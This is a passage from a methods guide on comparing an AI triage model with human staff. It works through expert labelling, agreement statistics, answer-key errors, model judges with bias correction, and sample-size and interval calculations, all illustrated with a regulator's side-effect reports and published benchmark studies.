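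The custodian logs every scoring run, with the date, the exact version and settings, and who saw the result. A run that crashes before anyone sees a score doesn't count as a use of the set, but a run that someone stops after seeing a partial score does. The regulator should publish the number of versions scored along with the result, so that readers can judge how much of the best score might be due to luck. Singh and colleagues wanted Chatbot Arena to go further by publishing the score of every variant and limiting private variants to perhaps three at a time.

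The regulator also needs a reserve set, because it has allowed for one retest if the first result is inconclusive. It can draw both sets at once and seal the second without labels. The panel labels the reserve only if the regulator needs it, so keeping one takes little extra work. Nobody should score a model on the reserve early to see how the retest might go.

Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to decide, before releasing a benchmark, when they will revise or retire it. The regulator could retire its set once the team or the supplier has seen any of the reports or their labels, or has changed the model in response to a final score. It should also retire the set if the definition of "urgent" changes, or if the leading models score so close together that 640 reports are too few to tell them apart. The retired reports can join the development set, which the team can use to score as many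 versions as it likes.

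## Scoring answers with experts

The custodian now has 640 held-out reports, but nobody has decided which are urgent. The panel has to label them before anyone can score the model, and each wrong label will count against whoever sorted that report correctly.

### Producing the reference answers

The regulator first chooses the experts. They should know side-effect reports better than the staff they will be compared with, and they should come from a different team, because colleagues pick up each other's habits. A job title is weak evidence of skill at this task, so candidates also take a qualifying test on development reports.

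The panel then writes a rubric, the rules for scoring. If the rubric defines urgent only as "serious", each expert will decide what that covers. A better rubric classes a report as urgent if it describes a death, a hospital admission or a lasting disability. It also settles awkward cases, such as an admission that doctors had planned before the patient took the drug. The experts practise on batches of development reports, compare their labels and reword any rule they interpreted differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record each change to a rubric, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If a change alters the meaning of "urgent", the panel also has to relabel the 500 reports on which the staff's 82% is based.

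Once the rubric is final, two experts label each held-out report without seeing each other's labels, the staff's label or any of the model's output. A third expert settles disagreements after reading both sets of reasons, without knowing who wrote them. The disputed reports stay in the test. If the first two experts agree on 90% of the reports, the third has 64 to settle.

The custodian seals the final labels before the model runs, so that its output can't influence them. Someone will probably later find a label that looks wrong, usually because the model gave a different answer. Suppose the model's answer differs from the panel's label on 90 of 640 reports, and on a second look the panel changes its label to the model's answer on 15 of them. The model's score rises from 86% to 88%. But nobody has rechecked the 550 matches, and in some of those the model and the panel may have made the same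 mistake. Rechecking only the mismatches can raise the score but never lower it. A fair recheck also includes a random sample of the matches, and the experts aren't told which reports are matches and which are mismatches. The regulator should publish the score under both the original and the corrected labels.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two experts can agree on most reports and still disagree about most of the urgent ones. This could happen, for example, when two panel members practise on 100 development reports about vaccines, where urgent cases are rarer than usual.

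| | Second expert says urgent | Second expert says routine |
|---|---|---|
| First expert says urgent | 5 | 5 |
| First expert says routine | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90% of the reports. But each calls 10% urgent, so if they had handed out their labels at random, they would both have said "routine" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both said "urgent" 1% of the time. Chance alone gives 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the experts achieved:

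κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is low here because the experts agreed on only 5 of the 15 reports that at least one of them called urgent. The estimate is also rough, because with 100 reports the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8.

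Kappa depends on how common urgent reports are, so it is hard to compare across sets. The staff and the panel agreed on only 82% of the 500 baseline reports, yet their kappa was 0.49, because more of those reports were urgent and chance agreement was only 64%. I would therefore not set a fixed pass mark for kappa.

Reading the disputed reports is more useful. If the experts interpreted a rule differently, they can reword it, and if one of them is stricter than the others, more practice may help. Other disagreements arise because the report contains too little information. If the experts remain evenly split on 10% of the reports, the final labels for those reports are close to coin tosses, so even the best possible system would match only about 95% of all the labels.

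### Errors in the answer key

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, shows how wrong reference answers can get into a test. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They offered $500,000 in prizes for questions and rejected any that leading models could answer. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write such questions. The models failed to answer about 13,000, which then went to human reviewers.

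This filter is more likely to keep questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. If only 4% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer and all of those passed the filter, they would make up about a fifth of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers.

The reviewers missed some errors. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed mistakes when it tested its agents on the biology and chemistry questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that FutureHouse's experts found published research directly contradicting 29% of the answers to text-only questions in those subjects, give or take 3.7 points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only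 a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The benchmark's makers then checked the answers themselves and found an error rate of 18%. On a health-focused subset, their figure rose from 18% to 25% under a different counting rule. If 18% of the reference answers are wrong, a scientist who answered every question correctly would score about 82%.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. For each faulty question, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and other experts chose the final version. The recheck confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left the other 689 unsettled. Some revisions changed only the explanation of the answer, which isn't scored. Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer needed correcting.

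| Model | Corrected questions: before | After | Whole benchmark: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 33.4% | 43.3% |

On the corrected questions, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is small enough to be due to chance, but the errors had lowered its score by about 8 points more than they lowered Claude's. On the whole benchmark the order stayed the same, though Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7 points to 5. Zhai and colleagues used leading models to help find and repair the errors, so some of the new answers may be biased towards those models' answers.

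Wrong labels could also reverse the regulator's comparison. Suppose the panel mislabels 32 of the 640 reports, and the staff make the same mistake on 24 of them because they trained with the same people. The model sorts all 32 correctly. The staff wrongly gain 24 matches and wrongly lose 8, which raises their score by 2.5 percentage points. The model wrongly loses 32 matches, which lowers its score by 5 points. If the model were 5 points better than the staff, it would appear 2.5 points worse.

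### When experts compare the outputs

Reference answers work when experts can settle the right answer in advance and anyone can recognise a match. An urgent-or-routine label meets both conditions. But if the regulator also wants the model to summarise each report for the case officer, an expert has to read the summaries, because two good ones may not share a single sentence.

Experts can score each summary against a rubric, checking whether it names the drug, whether it includes whatever made the report urgent, and whether it invents anything. *LifeSciBench*, OpenAI's test of applied life science research, uses rubrics written by experts instead of scoring the final answer alone. Experts can also compare two summaries of the same report side by side and choose the better one. This is often easier than giving marks, but the better summary may still be unusable. The regulator can use side-by-side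 comparison to find out whether the model writes as well as the staff, and a rubric to count unacceptable failures, such as leaving out a death.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used side-by-side comparison to test models on professional work. Experts in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs. They needed at least four years' experience (the average was 14) and had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so testing one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time.

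The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Newer models have overtaken all seven, but the study is still one of the most careful examples of expert scoring.

Its blinding was imperfect. The researchers removed the models' names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader who disliked AI, or one particular model, could have acted on these clues. An evaluator can measure the problem by having graders guess the source of each piece of work after scoring it. If their guesses are much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

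The experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other a win or a loss. Two graders who picked winners by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa, which they considered less suitable for scores with three ordered levels, although weighted versions exist for such scores. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Averaging nine verdicts per task removes much of the random disagreement, but it does not remove preferences the experts share, such as one for attractive formatting.

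### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests can replace expert scoring only if they measure what the experts care about. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) checked this for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program. METR recruited four maintainers (people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the automated tests. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change.

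The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. With this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 points lower than in the automated tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without it. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the fault.

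Using human-written changes as the baseline was a good decision, because otherwise the maintainers' own inconsistency would have counted against the models. But the sample of 47 is small, so the confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty. Even if the true rate were 55%, the gap would still be about 16 points.

The maintainers did not have the automated checks they normally use, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. The models also had only one attempt, whereas people can usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model dates from 2025. But the study shows that passing the tests is a poor substitute for a maintainer's approval. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests can also be too strict,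 because a project's developers wrote them to check one specific change.

### Extending expert scores with a model judge

Few evaluators can get 2,000 hours of expert time for each model, so many have a language model score the answers. RAND, an American research organisation, describes expert grading as slow and expensive, but warns that model judges are biased and often disagree with experts, particularly in specialised scientific fields. An evaluator should treat a judge's score as an estimate of the score an expert would give, and measure how often it is wrong. The International Network wants evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

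Patwardhan and colleagues trained an AI judge to imitate GDPval's experts. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Random guessing would give 50% agreement, so the judge reached only about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. The judge was based on GPT-5 and agreed less with the experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models.

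High agreement between judges is weak evidence that their verdicts are correct, because judges can share a mistake, as Messing warned. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three small models from different companies judged work on GDPval tasks, and each pair agreed on 72.3% to 77.2% of their verdicts. That agreement is not a reason to trust the models more than the professionals.

To validate its judge, the regulator draws a random sample of summaries and has both the experts and the judge score them. Suppose the judge passes 95% of the summaries that the experts call good and 20% of those they call bad. It then passes 70% of a much larger set. If θ is the true share of good summaries in that set,

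0.70 = 0.95θ + 0.20(1 − θ), so θ = (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) ≈ 0.67

The judge's 70% therefore implies a true rate of about 67%. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. With these error rates, the uncorrected score is too high for systems with a true rate below 80% and too low for those above it, so systems look more alike than they are. True rates of 60% and 90% would be scored as 65% and 87.5%.

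The correction removes the bias but widens the confidence interval, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 summaries, and the experts and the judge both score a separate random sample of 200. The interval around 67% extends about 6.6 points on each side. The experts' 200 scores alone would give 6.5 points, so the judge adds nothing. By the formula in Lee and colleagues' paper, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time before this method can beat the experts' scores alone, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of answers. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though one was on an easier benchmark.

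Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same scores by starting from the experts' result and using the judge to correct for luck in the choice of sample. Suppose the experts pass 66% of the 200 summaries, while the judge passes 69% of the same 200 and 70% of the other 1,000. The one-point difference between the judge's figures suggests that the 200 were slightly worse than usual, so the method raises the experts' 66% to about 67%. The judge's leniency hardly matters, because it raises both of the judge's figures.

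A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge more weight the better it tracks the experts. If the judge is useless, its weight falls to almost zero, leaving the experts' result. In this example, the interval would be about ±4.6 points, as narrow as one from about 400 expert scores. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found PPI++ more precise than the older correction.

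The older correction does have one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which requires the experts' sample to come from the same population as the other answers. The older correction still works if the sample contains a different share of good answers, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

### One judge, two systems

Those error rates may differ between the systems being judged. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two model judges scored it about 12 points worse. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same set of error rates, Gemma 3 appeared 33 points worse with one judge and 22 points worse with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

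The correction made the comparison worse because both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when Qwen had written them. One of the judges, Gemma 4, is from the same family as Gemma 3, so evaluators can't assume that a judge will always favour models from its own family. PPI++, with a separate scored sample for each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead. But it estimated the lead at about 14 points, and most of its intervals missed the true value, because no correction can make the scores of such a poor judge reliable.

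The regulator could run into the same problem if its staff write tersely and the model writes fluently. Suppose 67% of each side's summaries are good, but the judge passes 20% of the staff's bad summaries and 40% of the model's. If the regulator applies the judge's error rates on staff summaries to both sides, the model will appear 9 points better.

The experts therefore have to score a random sample from each side, which doubles their work. If the regulator later changes the judge, it can run the new one on summaries the experts have already scored, but if it changes the model, the experts have to score a new sample.

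## Sample size for comparing an AI system with a baseline

The regulator had to choose the sample size, 640 held-out reports, before its panel labelled any of them. Too few reports would probably give an inconclusive result, while labelling more than necessary would waste weeks of the experts' time. The number needed depends on the margin, the acceptable risk of passing a bad model, the statistical power, and how often the model is right when the staff are wrong, or the reverse.

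### From the standard error to 627 reports

For each report, the analyst records +1 if only the model agrees with the panel, −1 if only the staff do, and 0 if both or neither do. The average of these values is the model's lead. Suppose the model and the staff are equally accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the reports. Then 10% of the values are +1, 10% are −1 and the rest are 0. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 0.20, so the standard error of the lead is √(0.20/n) for n reports.

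The model passes if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval lies above −5 points. Its measured lead therefore has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above −5, which limits the chance of passing a model exactly at the margin to 2.5%. If the model is truly as good as the staff, its measured lead will be above −0.84 standard errors 80% of the time. For such a model to pass with 80% power, 5 points must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

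0.05 = 2.80 × √(0.20/n), so n = 2.80² × 0.20 / 0.05² = 7.84 × 0.20 / 0.0025 ≈ 627

The regulator takes 640, a few more than it needs, in case the panel cannot label some. The standard error is then about 1.8 points, and the model passes if it scores no more than about 1.5 points below the staff.

If the model and the staff sorted different reports, the analyst would have to add their variances. At 82% agreement, each variance is 0.82 × 0.18, and their sum is 0.295. The regulator would need about 926 reports for each of the two, and the panel would have to label 1,852 reports instead of 627.

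| Design | Reports for a 5-point margin | Reports for a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, one side right on 10% of reports | 314 | 871 |
| Paired, one side right on 20% | 627 | 1,742 |
| Paired, one side right on 25% | 784 | 2,178 |
| Separate samples, for each side | 926 | 2,571 |

The margin matters most because the formula squares it. Halving the margin quadruples the number of reports.

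The same calculation gives the sample size needed to show that a model is better than the baseline, as *Superiority and non-inferiority* explains for medical trials. The analyst replaces the margin with the smallest lead worth detecting, and for right-or-wrong outcomes the required sample size changes only slightly. If the model's true lead is 4 points, the regulator needs about 970 reports for an 80% chance of showing that it is better. With 640 reports, the chance is about 62%.

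Under the regulator's plan, a model that is truly 2 points worse than the staff would pass a test on 640 reports only about 40% of the time, even though it is within the acceptable 5-point margin. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,740 reports, because the model is only 3 points from the margin. If the regulator expects to trade a little accuracy for speed, it should plan for the larger sample from the start.

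### What pairing gains

Reports that both sides get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which side is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about long videos, therefore calculates the minimum detectable difference from the share of items on which exactly one side is right:

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × √(share / n)

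Some pairs of methods in the audit differed in correctness on only 2.5% to 7.5% of items. With the same number of items, a 3.0-point gain between two such methods was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain between methods that differed more often.

*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the expected range for the share of cases that only one of the two sides gets right. The lowest value is the difference in accuracy between the two sides. The share is highest when the two sides make their errors independently, and pairing then has no advantage over separate samples. For a model and staff who each agree with the panel 82% of the time, the range is 0% to 29.5%.

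Miller expresses the same gain through the correlation between the two sides' scores:

SE(paired)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation

According to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), leading models' scores on individual questions correlate at 0.3 to 0.7 on popular benchmarks. The regulator's 20% corresponds to about 0.32, near the bottom of that range. A value this low is plausible, because a model and a person often struggle with different items. Keller and colleagues found that their estimates of how difficult GPQA-Diamond questions were for models were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty ratings.

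For this reason the regulator shouldn't use a rule of thumb from comparisons between models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. At 82% accuracy, the variance would be 0.148 and the formula would give a sample size of 463 reports. If the true variance is 0.20, a test with 463 reports has only about 67% power.

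### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the evaluator draws each item independently, but many benchmarks include several questions about the same text. A model that misunderstands the text will probably get several of them wrong, so ten questions about one text provide less information than ten questions that are each about a different text.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such tests:

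SE(clustered)² = SE(naive)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items from the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products in the sum are mostly positive and the standard error grows. To compare two systems, the analyst replaces each score with the difference between the systems' scores on that item.

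Adjusting the standard error for clustering can make it much larger. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller obtained a naive standard error of 0.44 points and a clustered one of 1.34, about three times as large. The test therefore gave only as much information as about 1,030 independent questions would. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was just 10% larger.

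Before choosing the items, an evaluator can estimate how much clustering will increase the required sample. Survey researchers multiply the required sample by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. Suppose the regulator drew 64 hospitals at random and took ten reports from each. If ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be 1.45, and the regulator would need about 910 reports instead of 627. The regulator avoids this increase by drawing reports at random from everything that arrives.

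Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school mathematics problem. When a small mathematics model answered 100 problems from 100 templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 51% of the time. A difference of 10 points between two models could then be chance. Going from five to ten variants per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

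Clustered methods also fail when there are very few clusters, because the variation between clusters has to be estimated from those few. With ten templates, resampling whole templates produced intervals that contained the true value 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, when all 40 tasks came from one software project, the equivalent method's intervals never contained it. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results on other items or systems, then multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage close to 95% on both benchmarks when each problem counted as a single pass or fail, but it did not work for scores based on the best of 16 attempts. Qiu also warns that ρ varies between models, so an estimate from one model may not suit another.

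### Running the model more than once

Repeated runs reduce only the error that comes from randomness in the responses. A formula from Miller shows how much they help:

n = (z(α/2) + z(β))² × (ω² + σ²(A)/K(A) + σ²(B)/K(B)) / δ²

For a 5% two-sided error rate and 80% power, the first factor is 7.84. ω² measures how much the true difference between systems A and B varies from item to item. The two σ² terms measure the randomness of each system's responses, K is the number of runs per item, and δ is the difference to detect. If the responses have no randomness, ω² is 1/9 and δ is 3 percentage points, the formula gives about 969 items.

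Miller also works through an example with 198 questions, where ω² is again 1/9 and each σ² is 1/6. With one run per question, the minimum detectable difference is 13.2 points. Ten runs per question reduce it to 7.5 points, and unlimited runs could not reduce it below about 6.6. The evaluator would need about 610 questions to reach 7.5 points with one run per question.

How much it helps to run each question repeatedly depends on the benchmark. Wang found that when two similar models answer the same questions, randomness in their responses usually contributes more to the error than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing the models' results on each question reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang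 did not adjust for clusters of related questions, so the gain may be smaller on benchmarks that contain them.

Treating repeated runs of the same item as new items makes the standard error too small. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) compared ways of giving feedback to coding models on 36 tasks, each repeated 13 times, which produced 468 pairs of results per model. The design effect, the factor by which correlation between runs reduces the effective sample size, ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At the high end, the 468 pairs were equivalent to only about 38 independent ones. A pilot study guided the number of repetitions, but power depended mainly on the number of tasks, which was not based on a calculation.

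The regulator can run the model several times on each report, but staff labelled each report only once and would remember some of them if asked to label them again. Suppose the model's label varies between runs on 10% of the reports and is right half the time on those. This randomness accounts for 0.025 of the variance of 0.20, so averaging the scores from five runs would reduce the panel's workload from 627 reports to about 564 and take very little computing time. The regulator must average the scores rather than score the model's most common label, unless it also plans to run the model five times on every new report.

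### Why a lower temperature does not help

Evaluators sometimes try to remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's responses vary. At temperature zero, the model in principle always produces its most probable response. Lowering the temperature makes repeated scores more stable, but not a better estimate of performance on new items.

Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At the normal temperature, the choice of questions contributes 1/12 to the variance and the model's randomness contributes 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half, and otherwise always gets it wrong. This removes the randomness but triples the variance between questions to 1/4, so the total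 is unchanged and repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it.

Wang found the same thing in real results. On CRUXEval, a programming benchmark, the total noise was similar at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, although more of it came from the choice of questions at 0.2.

Changing the temperature can also change the score. In Miller's second example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across questions, and lowering the temperature to zero raises its average score from 67% to 75%. The regulator should therefore test the model at the temperature it will use in practice. If a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, Miller suggests using the probability it gives to the correct answer as its score, which removes the randomness without changing the model's behaviour.

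### When the normal approximation fails

Miller's intervals assume that scores from many repeats of the test would follow a bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies this assumption for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) argue that many specialised tests are too small for the theorem to apply.

The ordinary formula for the standard error gives confidence intervals that are too narrow when a test has few questions. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, for example, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues tested the formula by drawing 100 true accuracy levels at random between 0% and 100% and simulating 200 tests at each level for sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the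 bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, were also too narrow.

For a single score, they recommend the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. They also recommend a Bayesian interval, which treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely at first and then updates on the results. After s correct answers out of n, this interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution. For 20 out of 20, its lower end is also 84%.

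Bowyer and colleagues also provide Bayesian methods for paired and clustered tests, which performed better than the usual formulas on small samples in their simulations. The clustered simulation favoured their method because they generated the data from the same statistical model that the method assumes. When they tried data that did not match their starting assumptions about accuracy, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the ordinary ones.

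For a paired test with few disagreements, the analyst can also use McNemar's test. It uses only the items that either the model or the baseline, but not both, got right, and calculates the probability that fair coin tosses would split them at least as unevenly. The usual exact version is too cautious, and *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends a "mid-p" version that counts only half the probability of the observed split. If the model is right on 14 of 19 such items, the exact version gives a probability of 6.4% and the mid-p version 4.1%. Both versions test whether the model and the baseline are equally good, so the regulator would still need a confidence interval to check its 5-point margin.

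The objection makes little difference to the regulator's main result. If the model agrees with the panel on 86% of 640 reports, the ordinary interval runs from 83.3% to 88.7% and the Wilson interval from 83.1% to 88.5%. The objection matters more for small subgroups and for scores close to 0% or 100%.

### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates how able each system is and how difficult each item is at the same time. In its simplest form, it assumes that

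log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the system − difficulty of the item

where p is the system's chance of getting the item right, and that the difficulties follow a bell curve. Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases they obtained narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than they could by averaging scores.

The analysis can also show whether new questions or repeated runs would help more. The models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Their performance on the table task varied less between runs of the same question, but more between questions, than on the logic task. An evaluator would therefore gain more from new questions on the table task and from repeated runs on the logic task.

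The mixed model's narrower intervals depend on assumptions that a simple average does not need. If question difficulties don't follow a bell curve, or if some questions are hard for one system and easy for another, the simplest mixed model may give misleading results. Analysts can check some of these assumptions against the data. Mixed models are most useful when many systems answer the same questions several times. The regulator has one system, one set of staff labels and a single number to estimate, so a paired difference is enough.

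| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Both sides handle the same items, at least several hundred | Paired difference with an ordinary interval |
| The two sides handle different items | Separate variances, added together |
| Items come from dozens of sampled groups or more | Clustered standard errors |
| Items come from only a few groups | Correlation from earlier results, used to widen the interval |
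| Fewer than a few hundred items | Wilson or Bayesian interval, with a paired or clustered version where needed |
| Many systems, shared items and repeated runs | Mixed model, checked against simple averages |

None of these methods suits a ceiling on very rare failures, which needs its own calculation.

### How common weak tests are

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined claimed improvements on GLUE, a set of language tasks that was a standard benchmark before the current generation of models. It estimated the power of each comparison using data from the others. Only 46% of the comparisons were likely to have had at least 80% power. On one task with 1,725 items, a new system had to beat the best existing one by 1.62 points for the test to detect the difference reliably, but the average claimed improvement was 0.63 points.

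Experiments in which people rated a system's output were often even smaller. Card and colleagues reviewed such experiments from a leading 2019 conference and found that 69% used 100 items or fewer. In their simulations, a typical design with three raters and 100 items could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

Weak tests also exaggerate the differences they find. Suppose the regulator's model truly leads the staff by 4 points, and the regulator tests it on 100 paired reports. The measured lead must be at least 8.7 points to count as significant, so any significant lead would be more than twice the true lead. If people publish only significant results, readers will see only the exaggerated ones.

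A large benchmark can still be too small to separate adjacent models in a ranking. Chandrahas (2026) re-examined nine models from 2024 on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions, in *evalci*, a paper about a software library for analysing evaluation results. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

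Nine models make 36 pairs, so some equally good pairs would probably appear different by chance. Chandrahas therefore used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. Without the correction, all three gaps would have counted as significant. Chandrahas also lacked the models' answers to individual questions and had to use an unpaired test. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive, so three is an upper bound on the number of pairs that the data can't separate. The analysis gives good reason to distrust the exact order of a ranking, but it doesn't show that the models in each of the three pairs were equally good.

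### Taking the variance from a pilot

The regulator's calculation used 20% as the share of reports on which exactly one side is right. An evaluator can estimate this share from a pilot, a small trial run before the main test. With only two possible labels, exactly one side is right whenever the model and the staff disagree, so the regulator can estimate the share without the panel. It runs the model on the 500 development reports and finds that the model's labels differ from the staff's on 100, or 20%.

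The 95% interval around the 20% estimate runs from about 16.5% to 23.5%, which puts the required sample between about 520 and 740 reports. The regulator can narrow this range with little effort by comparing the labels on several thousand other old reports, as long as it keeps the held-out set sealed. If it cannot do that, it should plan for a sample near the top of the range, because 640 reports would give only about 74% power if the true share were 23.5%.

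A team can use development data to estimate accurately the share of items on which two systems will disagree. Card and colleagues compared systems on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, and found a correlation of 0.99 between how often pairs of systems agreed on the development data and how often they agreed on the final test. The estimate requires both sets to come from the same population. If the team changes the model's instructions, it should count the disagreements again.

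The pilot should be used to estimate the variance, but the difference to detect should be the smallest one that would change the decision. In the study of feedback to coding models, the pilot found an average improvement of 0.119 with a standard deviation of 0.309, which implied 55 pairs per model. A small pilot can easily overestimate the improvement by a factor of two, and if this one had, the study would have needed about four times as many pairs.

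When items come in groups, Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. With only six source questions, the predicted effect of concentrating the test on ten templates was between 38% too low and 20% too high in most trials. Earlier results can replace a pilot. On SWE-bench Verified, the published results of three systems were enough to predict the effect for a typical new system. Messing found that when language models do the scoring, a pilot can also show which of more items, more judges or different instructions would narrow the interval most.

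### When experts can score only 100 items

If the panel could label only 100 reports, the regulator should calculate the minimum detectable difference before the panel starts work. With 100 random reports, it is 2.80 × √(0.20/100), or about 12.5 points. A model exactly as good as the staff would have only about a 20% chance of meeting the 5-point margin.

*Qistas* (2026), a pre-registered protocol for testing whether language models are fair, states in advance the smallest differences it can detect. With 100 pairs of items, it can detect an average difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, or 0.32 after allowing for clustering. Within a single domain, which has only 40 pairs, these figures rise to 0.45 and 0.52. A finding of "no difference" in one domain will therefore be much weaker evidence than the same finding overall.

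The regulator can compare the model and the staff more precisely with the same 100 labels by using them only where the two disagree. It draws 500 reports at random, runs the model on all of them, and sends the panel the roughly 100 on which the model's and staff's labels differ. Suppose the panel sides with the model on 52 and with the staff on 48. The model's lead is then 4 reports out of 500, or 0.8 points, with an interval from about −3.1 to 4.7, so the model meets the 5-point margin. The same lead on 100 random reports would have an interval from about −8 to 10. Labeling only the disagreements raises the chance of passing a model as good as the staff from about 20% to 71%.

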